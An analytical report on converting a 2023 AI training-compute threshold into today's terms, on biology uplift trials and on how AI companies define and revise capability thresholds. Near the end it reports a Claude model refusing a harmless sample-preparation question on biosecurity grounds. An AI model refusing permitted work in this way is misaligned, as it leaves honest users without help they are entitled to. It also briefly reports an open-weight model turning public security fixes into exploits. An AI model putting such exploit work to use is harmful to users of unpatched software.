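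*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to economists' measure of productivity, which is the growth in output that growth in inputs does not explain. Ball and Mankiw's NAIRU was also a remainder of this kind. In each case, any error in the equation ends up in the estimate.

One way to separate methods from compute is to compare models trained with the same methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines scores from 38 tests into a single capability scale and assumes that

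capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the slope and b represents the quality of the methods. The paper estimates k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes trained in the same way. It then uses that slope to calculate b for other models. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

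This estimate divides by an uncertain slope, which also made the NAIRU hard to estimate. Here the ratio is in an exponent, so the result is even more sensitive to errors in the slope. The Llama 2 family's slope of 0.20 implies improvement by a factor of 4 a year, while Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12 implies a factor of 20. Including statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1 (no improvement) and 50.

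### Why other estimates are higher or lower

The estimate of 60 times a year comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how governments could restrain AI development. For each of several capability levels, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before. He then averaged the slopes, using weights he calls subjective. According to Epoch AI, the median slope gives a factor of 16 a year. Scher's overall guess was 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

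This measures how fast developers catch up with a capability that another developer has already reached. Catching up is easier than getting there first, because the later developer can train on the earlier model's outputs and knows the goal is achievable. Epoch AI distinguishes an "access effect", which lets more developers reach a given level, from a "performance effect", which lets the leading developers go further. Training on another model's outputs mostly has an access effect. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise finds that advances by the leading models come mainly from more compute, and that better methods matter most for the models behind them.

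Catch-up estimates also depend on which models happen to set the records. If the first model to reach some level used far more compute than it needed, the next one seems to show an enormous improvement. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that, taken literally, this implies a 5¹²-fold improvement in efficiency per year, or about 244 million-fold. One of the slopes in Scher's data implies a 30,000-fold improvement per year.

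Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured what it cost to run a model to get a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the best-value models, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of this came from cheaper chips and from competition, which forces companies to accept lower profits. To remove the effect of competition, they used only models that anyone can download and run, since no single company can charge much above cost for those. After they also adjusted for cheaper chips, the price still fell by a factor of about 3 a year.

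This matches the figure that Ho and colleagues found for training, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the agreement as a reason to pool the two kinds of estimate. But the agreement could be a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, argues that prices fell mainly because developers used large models to train small ones that are cheap to run. Training small models this way doesn't reduce the compute needed to train the large ones. The rate of decline also varies widely around the single figure of 3. Within the science test, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7.

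Epoch AI's latest best guess, from February 2026, is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. This estimate is higher than Ho's earlier figure partly because it includes improvements made after a model's main training run, such as teaching it to reason at length before answering. Ho describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy" and says better data may account for more of the gain than better algorithms do. The distinction matters little for a limit on training compute, since either one lets a developer do more with the same number of operations.

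### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho and colleagues' original rate implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient over roughly a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the improvements responsible by training small models with and without particular innovations. Together, the innovations reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate effects. Adding published estimates for innovations they didn't test still gave a total factor of less than 100 for small models.

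They then compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the larger training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of data, which developers adopted in 2022, contributes another factor of 3.7. With the smaller innovations included, the total is 3,360, or about four-fifths of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

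So most of the gain they could account for came from two changes whose benefits grew as training runs got larger. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case in which developers switched to transformers in 2018, then kept training larger models without improving their methods again. If the transformer's advantage were ten times greater at 2025's scale than at 2018's, a regression like Ho's would show a further tenfold improvement in methods, even though only the amount of compute had changed.

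This affects how far the old rate applies to a limit set in 2023. The models of that year were already transformers, and developers already knew the better rule for dividing compute, so a regulator measuring efficiency gains since then should compare new models with the methods of 2023, not those of 2012. Gundlach and colleagues show that the efficiency of one series of ever-larger models grows by 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, because the newer design's advantage over the transformer stays constant at twofold.

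Later evidence supports a rate of about 3. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate 3.5 a year from data that run to 2025. Gundlach's newer estimate, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is about 1.6 a year with data and model size held constant. It is lower partly because it excludes gains from better data.

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues have a serious weakness. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 depends on extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000. The experiments also leave out the reasoning models that appeared later. But they directly showed the LSTM falling further behind as the target became harder, which is strong evidence against using a single rate for every size of model.

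### Converting the 2023 limit

From the end of October 2023 to early December 2026 is about 3.1 years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then

present equivalent = 10²⁶ / r^3.1

If r is 3, the divisor is about 30 and the equivalent is 3×10²⁴. If r is 60, the divisor is about 325,000 and the equivalent is 3×10²⁰. The table applies the same calculation to the other estimates for training.

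| Estimate | Yearly factor | Equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 | 2×10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3 | 3×10²⁴ |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 4×10²³ |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 8×10²² |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 2×10²² |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 3×10²⁰ |

Small differences in the yearly rate become large over three years. Epoch AI's interval of 2-fold to 50-fold a year corresponds to limits from about 10²⁵ down to 5×10²⁰, which differ by a factor of more than 20,000.

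A new limit of 3×10²⁰ FLOP is not credible. A single chip that performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach it in about nine days. If the figure were right, anyone who could rent one such chip for that long could now train a model equal to a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2023.

The rate of 60 also measures how quickly developers catch up with an existing model, which is not what the conversion requires. Somebody had to reach the capability before others could match it with less computing, and in October 2023 there was probably no model at 10²⁶ FLOP to match. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest training runs have now likely exceeded that level. Ho and colleagues warn that they have no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one. If the largest gains appear only in large training runs, a limit converted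 to a small scale will be too low.

A comparison over a longer period also suggests a much slower rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2, from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge questions. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat cost $73. The author attributes a factor of about 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of about 100 for everything else over seven years, or 1.9 per year. At 60 times a year, that factor would have been nearly three trillion. GPT-2 is small by current standards, so this comparison probably understates the gains for larger models, but not by enough to make the higher rate plausible.

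The lower rate gives a more reasonable starting point, although a regulator who adopted 3×10²⁴ FLOP would still be relying on a rough estimate. The conversion also preserves any mistake in the original limit. If models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 would have been harmless, models with the same capability today are harmless too.

### What a single rate leaves out

Training compute doesn't include the computing a model does when it answers a question. A developer can have the model reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best. Ho and a co-author estimated that the first reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times more compute in their main training run. Ho and colleagues' 2024 rate excludes such gains. If the factor of ten applied to every dangerous capability, the converted limit of 3×10²⁴ would drop to 3×10²³. *Beyond Training* (Ansari,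 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a larger effect, in which a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training needs only 10²⁴ because the model does more computing when it answers.

Those gains cost money each time someone uses the model. *The Price of Progress* reports that the price of running the leading models has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the price of reaching any given score has fallen. About half of the improvement on the science test over time was associated with higher spending on running the models. This expense could limit who can use the most dangerous abilities. *The Closing Window*, which proposes that governments monitor all large clusters of AI chips, notes that abilities that need a lot of computing at the time of use may be practical only on such clusters. But an attacker who needs a single good answer can afford to pay much more per answer than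 a business that needs a million.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, raises the question of which model's compute to count. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. Compute needs fell by a factor of more than 30 if we count only the smaller model, but did not fall at all if we count both. The right choice depends on the purpose of the limit. A regulator who wants notice before anyone reaches a new capability should include the larger model, because nobody can distil a model that doesn't exist yet. If the regulator instead wants to know how many people could soon have the same capability, only the smaller model should count, and the catch-up rate is more relevant.

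Fine-tuning can also add a lot of capability with very little compute. Epoch AI cites estimates that an individual improvement made after the main training run usually helps as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. As with the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested, one can't assume that these gains multiply when combined. Tools add capability without changing the model. Ansari describes how a model of modest ability becomes a powerful agent when software lets it search, run programs, keep notes and try again. Someone can build that software long after the developer has reported the training compute.

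Adjusting the limit for all of this risks counting the same gain twice. Epoch AI's factor of 10 a year already includes some of the gain from reasoning models, so a regulator who starts from that rate and then divides by another 10 for reasoning would set the limit too low.

### Breaks in the trend

Capability trends reflect both growth in compute and everything that makes compute more productive. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Several tests suggest that capability began to rise faster in 2024.

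*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits two straight lines to the scores of the leading models, using the data to estimate the date at which the lines meet. The fitted lines meet in April 2024, when the rate of improvement rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, an increase of 95 percent. In simulations with no change in speed, the test wrongly detected a doubling in 38 percent of cases on average. In simulations with a real doubling, it could usually detect the change within two or three months.

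Epoch AI now publishes a version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure called the "time horizon", which is the length of software task that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes people. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the time horizon accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reports that the horizon doubled every 3.5 months for recent models, compared with every 7 months in METR's original estimate, which would be an acceleration of 100 percent. The size of the acceleration depends heavily on which models and dates one compares.

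Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted different curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted held-out data. Three measures showed strong evidence of faster progress since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models. However, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that the measures might share the same flaw. The distance between two points on a capability index depends on modelling assumptions, as the distance between two IQ scores does, and developers choose what to improve partly by looking at the tests. If the measures do share a flaw, the index and the time horizon could both speed up without confirming each other. The index also changes when Epoch AI revises it. It adopted a new statistical method in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*.

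Even an exact date for the break would show only when progress sped up. Suppose models become dangerous 30 points above today's level. They would reach that level in just under four years at 8 points a year, and in two years at 15. The faster rate leaves less time to prepare, but it doesn't change the dangerous level, and the trend doesn't show where that level is.

One important exception is that AI companies define some thresholds by the speed of progress. They worry that a model able to do AI research could produce better models, which would then do the research even faster. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes Anthropic's version, which applies when general AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or compute, caused much of the speedup.

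The second condition matters a good deal because a threshold based on speed alone would have come close to a false alarm in 2024. The pace of progress almost doubled that year, but the acceleration seems to have come from a new way of training and running models. METR has since looked at Anthropic directly and estimated in November 2026 that progress there had about doubled, according to the website Globaia. METR warned that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

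### Has the compute threshold moved?

If the threshold has moved, rather than having been wrong from the start, capability should still rise with compute when methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. They compared each model's training compute with its METR time horizon, which they mostly estimated from other tests. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope fitted both families fairly well. Models trained with ten times more compute could handle tasks about 2.8 times longer. The curve flattened somewhat for the largest models, but less so after the researchers adjusted for those models having too little training data for their size.

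Two families are a small sample, but the three Llama families in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also have positive slopes. This is good evidence against the simplest version of a mistaken threshold, in which compute is unrelated to capability. Compute is much less reliable for comparing models trained in different ways. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into improving a smaller model after its main training run. GPT-5 still scores higher on the capability scale, at 2.65 compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. A compute limit set between the two would therefore have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to the more capable GPT-5.

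Efficiency gains reduce the compute a given capability needs, and they are easily large enough to explain why capable models now stay under 10²⁶ FLOP, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models do. If efficiency has doubled since 2023, a model trained with 5×10²⁵ FLOP now matches one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP then. Even the lowest estimate in the table implies a fourfold gain. The timing also fits, since several of the estimates include data from after 2023. Image recognition is a second case in which compute needs fell quickly for years.

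There is less evidence that anyone has measured this cause independently. Most of the estimates are residuals from the same scores and compute figures that they are supposed to explain. Gundlach and colleagues are an exception, because they changed the methods experimentally and observed the result. Their experiments suggest that newer methods gain more from extra compute than older ones did, so the slope has changed as well as the level. If so, dividing the old limit by a single number will be roughly right only near the scale at which someone measured the improvement.

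Economists could not tell whether the NAIRU had moved or had weakened as a threshold until they estimated the slope again with data from the new period. Doing the same for AI would require families of recent models, each trained with the same methods at several sizes, up to about 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers seldom publish enough information for this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, and the newest dates from 2024.

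## How much AI capability is dangerous: trials, tests and incidents

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency measure how much compute a given capability needs, but not how much capability is dangerous. That depends on how much more harm people can do with a model than without it. Researchers measure part of this difference with randomised uplift trials.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

The largest public trial of this kind in a real biology laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and had them work on five tasks for eight weeks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three tasks represent the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions.

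*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed the three main tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

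The interval is wide because few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group made more partial progress, getting further at 21 of 22 steps, and 69 percent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is weak evidence that AI helped modestly and fairly good evidence that it did not help a lot.

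In the constructed model of AI harm, where the threshold is 20 points, a 2.62-fold increase corresponds to about 9 points. If laboratory skill were all that mattered, these AI models would have been well below the threshold.

The models were the best of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions and answers, so safeguards probably don't explain the result. A general lack of knowledge probably doesn't either, since earlier that year o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

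### Where the help was missing

Models of the same generation helped much more with tasks that needed only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners without it, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them.

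These two trials give very different slopes for the same capability. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people get only from practice and a model can't pass on in text. The laboratory trial gives this explanation some support, since both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

Bad advice also contributed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to pick the right pieces from a list, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used them. Only 29 began their last attempt with both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the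 bench was therefore up to 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent implied by the original count.

If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41 percent had succeeded, the trial would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial's result may therefore have been out of date within a year.

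Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to misusing biology need only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, the low success rate on the trial's harder tasks is less reassuring.

### Trials and tests with newer models

No published trial seems to have repeated the laboratory work with 2026 models. The newer evidence covers other people, other tasks, or models working alone.

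In 2026, Anthropic ran a trial of its Claude Mythos Preview model with 33 expert biologists. Those with AI scored an average of 0.64 for plans relating to a biological catastrophe, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. Graders found flaws in even the best plans and judged none fully workable. Experts already have the practical skills that beginners lack, so a result for one group is weak evidence about the other. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can widen access to biological design tools and extend what experts can do with them.

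The newest trial is a pilot in AI research, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the trial compares an older model with a newer one, it shows how much the extra capability adds. Estimating a threshold requires that slope, and a trial of AI against no AI gives only one point on the curve. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial in biology with this design.

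Developers also test models without human participants. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three such tests of OpenAI's latest model. The model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments in one test, invents methods for computational biology in another, and runs a simulated laboratory in the third. These tests are useful for questions about new science, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a person using the model will succeed, as the trials with beginners showed.

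### From laboratory success to an outbreak

Trials stop well before real harm, so estimating the risk of that harm depends on judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to estimate the chance that in 2028 humans would cause a disease outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

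The median estimate was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of beginners with AI could complete the laboratory tasks, 0.7 percent if 25 percent could, and 1.3 percent if half could. These figures lie close to a straight line that starts at 0.2 percent and rises by 0.02 points for every percentage point of beginners who succeed. On this reading, the forecasters thought two-thirds of the present risk did not depend on beginners' abilities. That makes sense, because their definition included laboratory accidents, and skilled attackers don't need the help a beginner would.

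The forecasters therefore expected the danger to rise with beginners' success, but a fivefold increase in success would only about double it. These estimates are opinions, and the same people had just misjudged the trial, with a median forecast that 27 percent of the AI group would succeed. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest off, at 40 percent. After learning the result, the group lowered its median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

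### How companies define the thresholds

Anthropic published the first company policy with capability thresholds in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (GovAI). The table gives the biology thresholds from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

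| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | The model can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need for a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19 |
| OpenAI | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help towards a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | The model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without people |
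| Google DeepMind | The model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | No second level |

None of these thresholds is a number, so each company decides which test results satisfy the words "significantly" and "meaningful". Anthropic admits that it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

The companies also judge their own models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Anthropic also decides internally, but since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. In the long run, Anthropic would prefer third parties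 to decide whether a developer's safety case is good enough.

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold, so it gets the stronger safeguards. In November, Anthropic judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

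Acting as if a model has crossed a threshold requires less evidence than showing that it has. Anthropic first did so in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, partly because small trials had shown that the model helped beginners plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The laboratory trial, which used the same model, later found little benefit. The precaution could still have been right, because a developer that fears harm more than needless safeguards should introduce safeguards below its best estimate of the threshold.

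Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold gets harder as models approach it. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

### When the definition changes

Companies have often revised their thresholds. In 2024, Google DeepMind set separate biology thresholds for helping amateurs and helping experts, then later replaced them with a single one. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in 2025. Anthropic added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes in March 2025 and split its threshold for AI research in two (Anthropic, 2026).

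The most important change for Mythos 5.2 came in May 2026. Until then, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the higher biology threshold covered models that could help moderately resourced, expert-backed teams. Under the new version, a model reaches the threshold only if it can do the work of a world-leading specialist from design to deployment. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic calls this a clarification, although the company's own history uses the word "revises".

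Helping a team seems easier than replacing its best specialist, so the new wording may have raised the threshold even though the danger stayed the same. If so, "not crossed" in November means something different than it did in April. Anthropic could settle this by judging one model under both wordings, just as statistical agencies publish old and new versions of a series when they change their method.

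Revising a threshold can still improve it. Economists had good reasons to change their measures of unemployment, and a threshold that describes the real obstacle to making a weapon is better than a vague one. But companies tend to revise a definition when their models are about to meet it, which makes it hard to tell a real correction from an excuse.

### When developers test again

A judgement about a model goes out of date as developers improve it, so the early policies set triggers for new tests. They measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better methods as extra compute. For example, training a model with twice the compute and methods three times as efficient multiplies effective compute by six. OpenAI's first framework called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled, Anthropic's policy at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

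How often that happens depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. The table shows the time between tests at two of the rates from the previous section if training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Increase in effective compute | Efficiency improves 3-fold a year | Efficiency improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 4-fold (Anthropic, 2023) | 6.1 months | 4.3 months |
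| 6-fold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 7.9 months | 5.5 months |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind added a three-month time limit to catch capability gains from fine-tuning and from better ways of using a finished model. After missing its deadline by three days, Anthropic extended the limit to six months in October 2024, arguing that rushing makes tests worse.

Anthropic's first policy also had a safety buffer. Tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below the threshold even with six times its effective compute. The next test was due at four times, so the developer was supposed to find out before a model became dangerous. Setting such a buffer requires knowing how fast the dangerous ability rises with compute. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one field its tests had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence.

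The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still required a follow-up assessment whenever a model moved to stronger safeguards, to check that it didn't need even stronger ones. Since February 2026 the company has published risk reports that cover all its deployed models together. This suits frequent releases, but it makes the trigger for a new assessment less precise than a stated increase in capability would.

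### Why a marginal threshold rises by itself

A new model adds no marginal risk if anyone can already download an equally capable one. A threshold defined by marginal risk therefore rises whenever downloadable models improve.

The constructed model shows by how much. Suppose each new model may add at most $80 million in yearly harm.

| Best freely available model | Harm it already makes possible | Limit for a new model | Harm at that limit |
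|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | 20.0 points | $90 million |
| 10 points | $30 million | 21.8 points | $110 million |
| 20 points | $90 million | 25.8 points | $170 million |
| 30 points | $270 million | 32.4 points | $350 million |

Total harm nearly quadruples even though every developer in the table obeys the rule. Someone who saw only that the limit rose from 20 to 32.4 points might conclude that the world had become better at withstanding AI, when attackers had become more dangerous.

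Tying the baseline to a fixed date prevents the drift. OpenAI's lower biology threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and a footnote to Anthropic's higher biology threshold refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, the limit in the example stays at 20 points whatever other developers release.

A developer that crosses the threshold must then decide what to do. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that restricting one closed model achieves little once open-weight models have nearly caught up. Meanwhile the restrictions inconvenience honest users. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a harmless question about preparing medical samples that Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. A molecular biologist graded two open-weight models' answers at 85 percent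 and the older Claude Opus 5's at 75 percent. He wrote the question himself and was the only judge, and there was only one question, but the example shows how a safeguard can inconvenience honest users with very little benefit.

Both companies therefore let their safeguards depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, but OpenAI must say so publicly and find that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic used to promise to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever others did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because a careful developer that stops might leave AI development to careless ones. GovAI thinks it is better on balance to be honest about such limits than to maintain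 promises that a company would break in practice.

A weakness of the argument is that each developer can cite the others, leaving nobody responsible for the total risk. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cyber and biology tasks in one evaluation, although it was only a few months behind leading closed models. If that makes a closed model's safeguards pointless, it also means that the danger already exists. A regulator needs to track marginal risk to decide whether a particular safeguard is worthwhile, and absolute risk to decide how much society needs to spend on defence.

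### Incidents in biology

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This suggests that attempts to misuse AI this way do occur, and that some come from trained people, about whom trials with beginners provide little evidence. It doesn't show that the model would have made them more likely to succeed.

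The other was a gap in the safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that classifiers were missing for 11 months from conversations with contractors who helped to train the models. In August, Anthropic downgraded the assessment of its safeguards that it had given in February. No attack seems to have followed, but people paid to rate answers are unlikely attackers, so this is a poor test of what the models can do without filters. It shows that a developer can overestimate how much of its models' use its safeguards cover. A threshold estimate based on the February assessment would have been too high.

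### GPT-2, an early alarm

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion adjustable values, and at first released only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam and to impersonate others in messages. Larger versions followed in May and August. In November OpenAI released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

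Nine months is a short record, and the full model was unavailable for most of that time, which could explain the lack of reported misuse. By August, however, two researchers from Brown University had trained a copy of similar size for about $50,000 and published it, so a determined propagandist had an alternative.

OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found texts from three versions of GPT-2. The average rating was 6.07 out of 10 for the version with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the full model. The more capable versions wrote more convincing text, though the last doubling in size added little.

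The alarm seems to have been wrong about the next step, from convincing text to harm. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its far more capable models, and that the models did not appear to have meaningfully increased the operations' audience. Propagandists seem to have lacked readers who trusted them, and better text did not fix that.

The evidence on mass propaganda therefore fits a mistaken threshold better than one that moved. If the threshold had only moved, the much better models of 2024 should have passed it, or a measured improvement in defences should explain why they had not. The evidence is thinner for spam and fraud, where attackers need no loyal audience and a single victim can make an attack profitable. OpenAI's decision may still have been sensible, because the company knew little about the slope in 2019 and a nine-month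 delay did little harm.

### Software flaws and the open-weight lag

Cybersecurity has far more outcome data than biology. More than 100,000 software flaws were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

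The number of exploited flaws can rise while the share stays steady, so a steady share isn't necessarily good news or evidence of a slope of zero. 1.4 percent of 100,000 is about 1,400 exploited flaws. If the share was the same the year before, the number then was below 700, so attackers may be exploiting twice as many flaws as they did. The final figure for 2026 could be higher, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws that researchers found in the autumn.

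If AI had helped only defenders, the share should have fallen by about half, roughly as Mosk found among the firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The steady overall share suggests that the rest of the world did not do as well, but it does not show why. AI may have helped attackers write working exploits, or attackers may simply have had more vulnerabilities to choose from.

The share is also a poor substitute for an attacker's success rate because its denominator is the number of recorded flaws, not the number of attempts. The number of recorded flaws depends mostly on how hard defenders look. To estimate the slope, researchers would need to know how many attacks used AI, how many of those succeeded, and how much damage they did.

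Recording more security flaws does not necessarily improve defences. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, it turned them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A fix can therefore help attackers before it protects anyone, so a measure of defence should track how many computers install the fix and how quickly.

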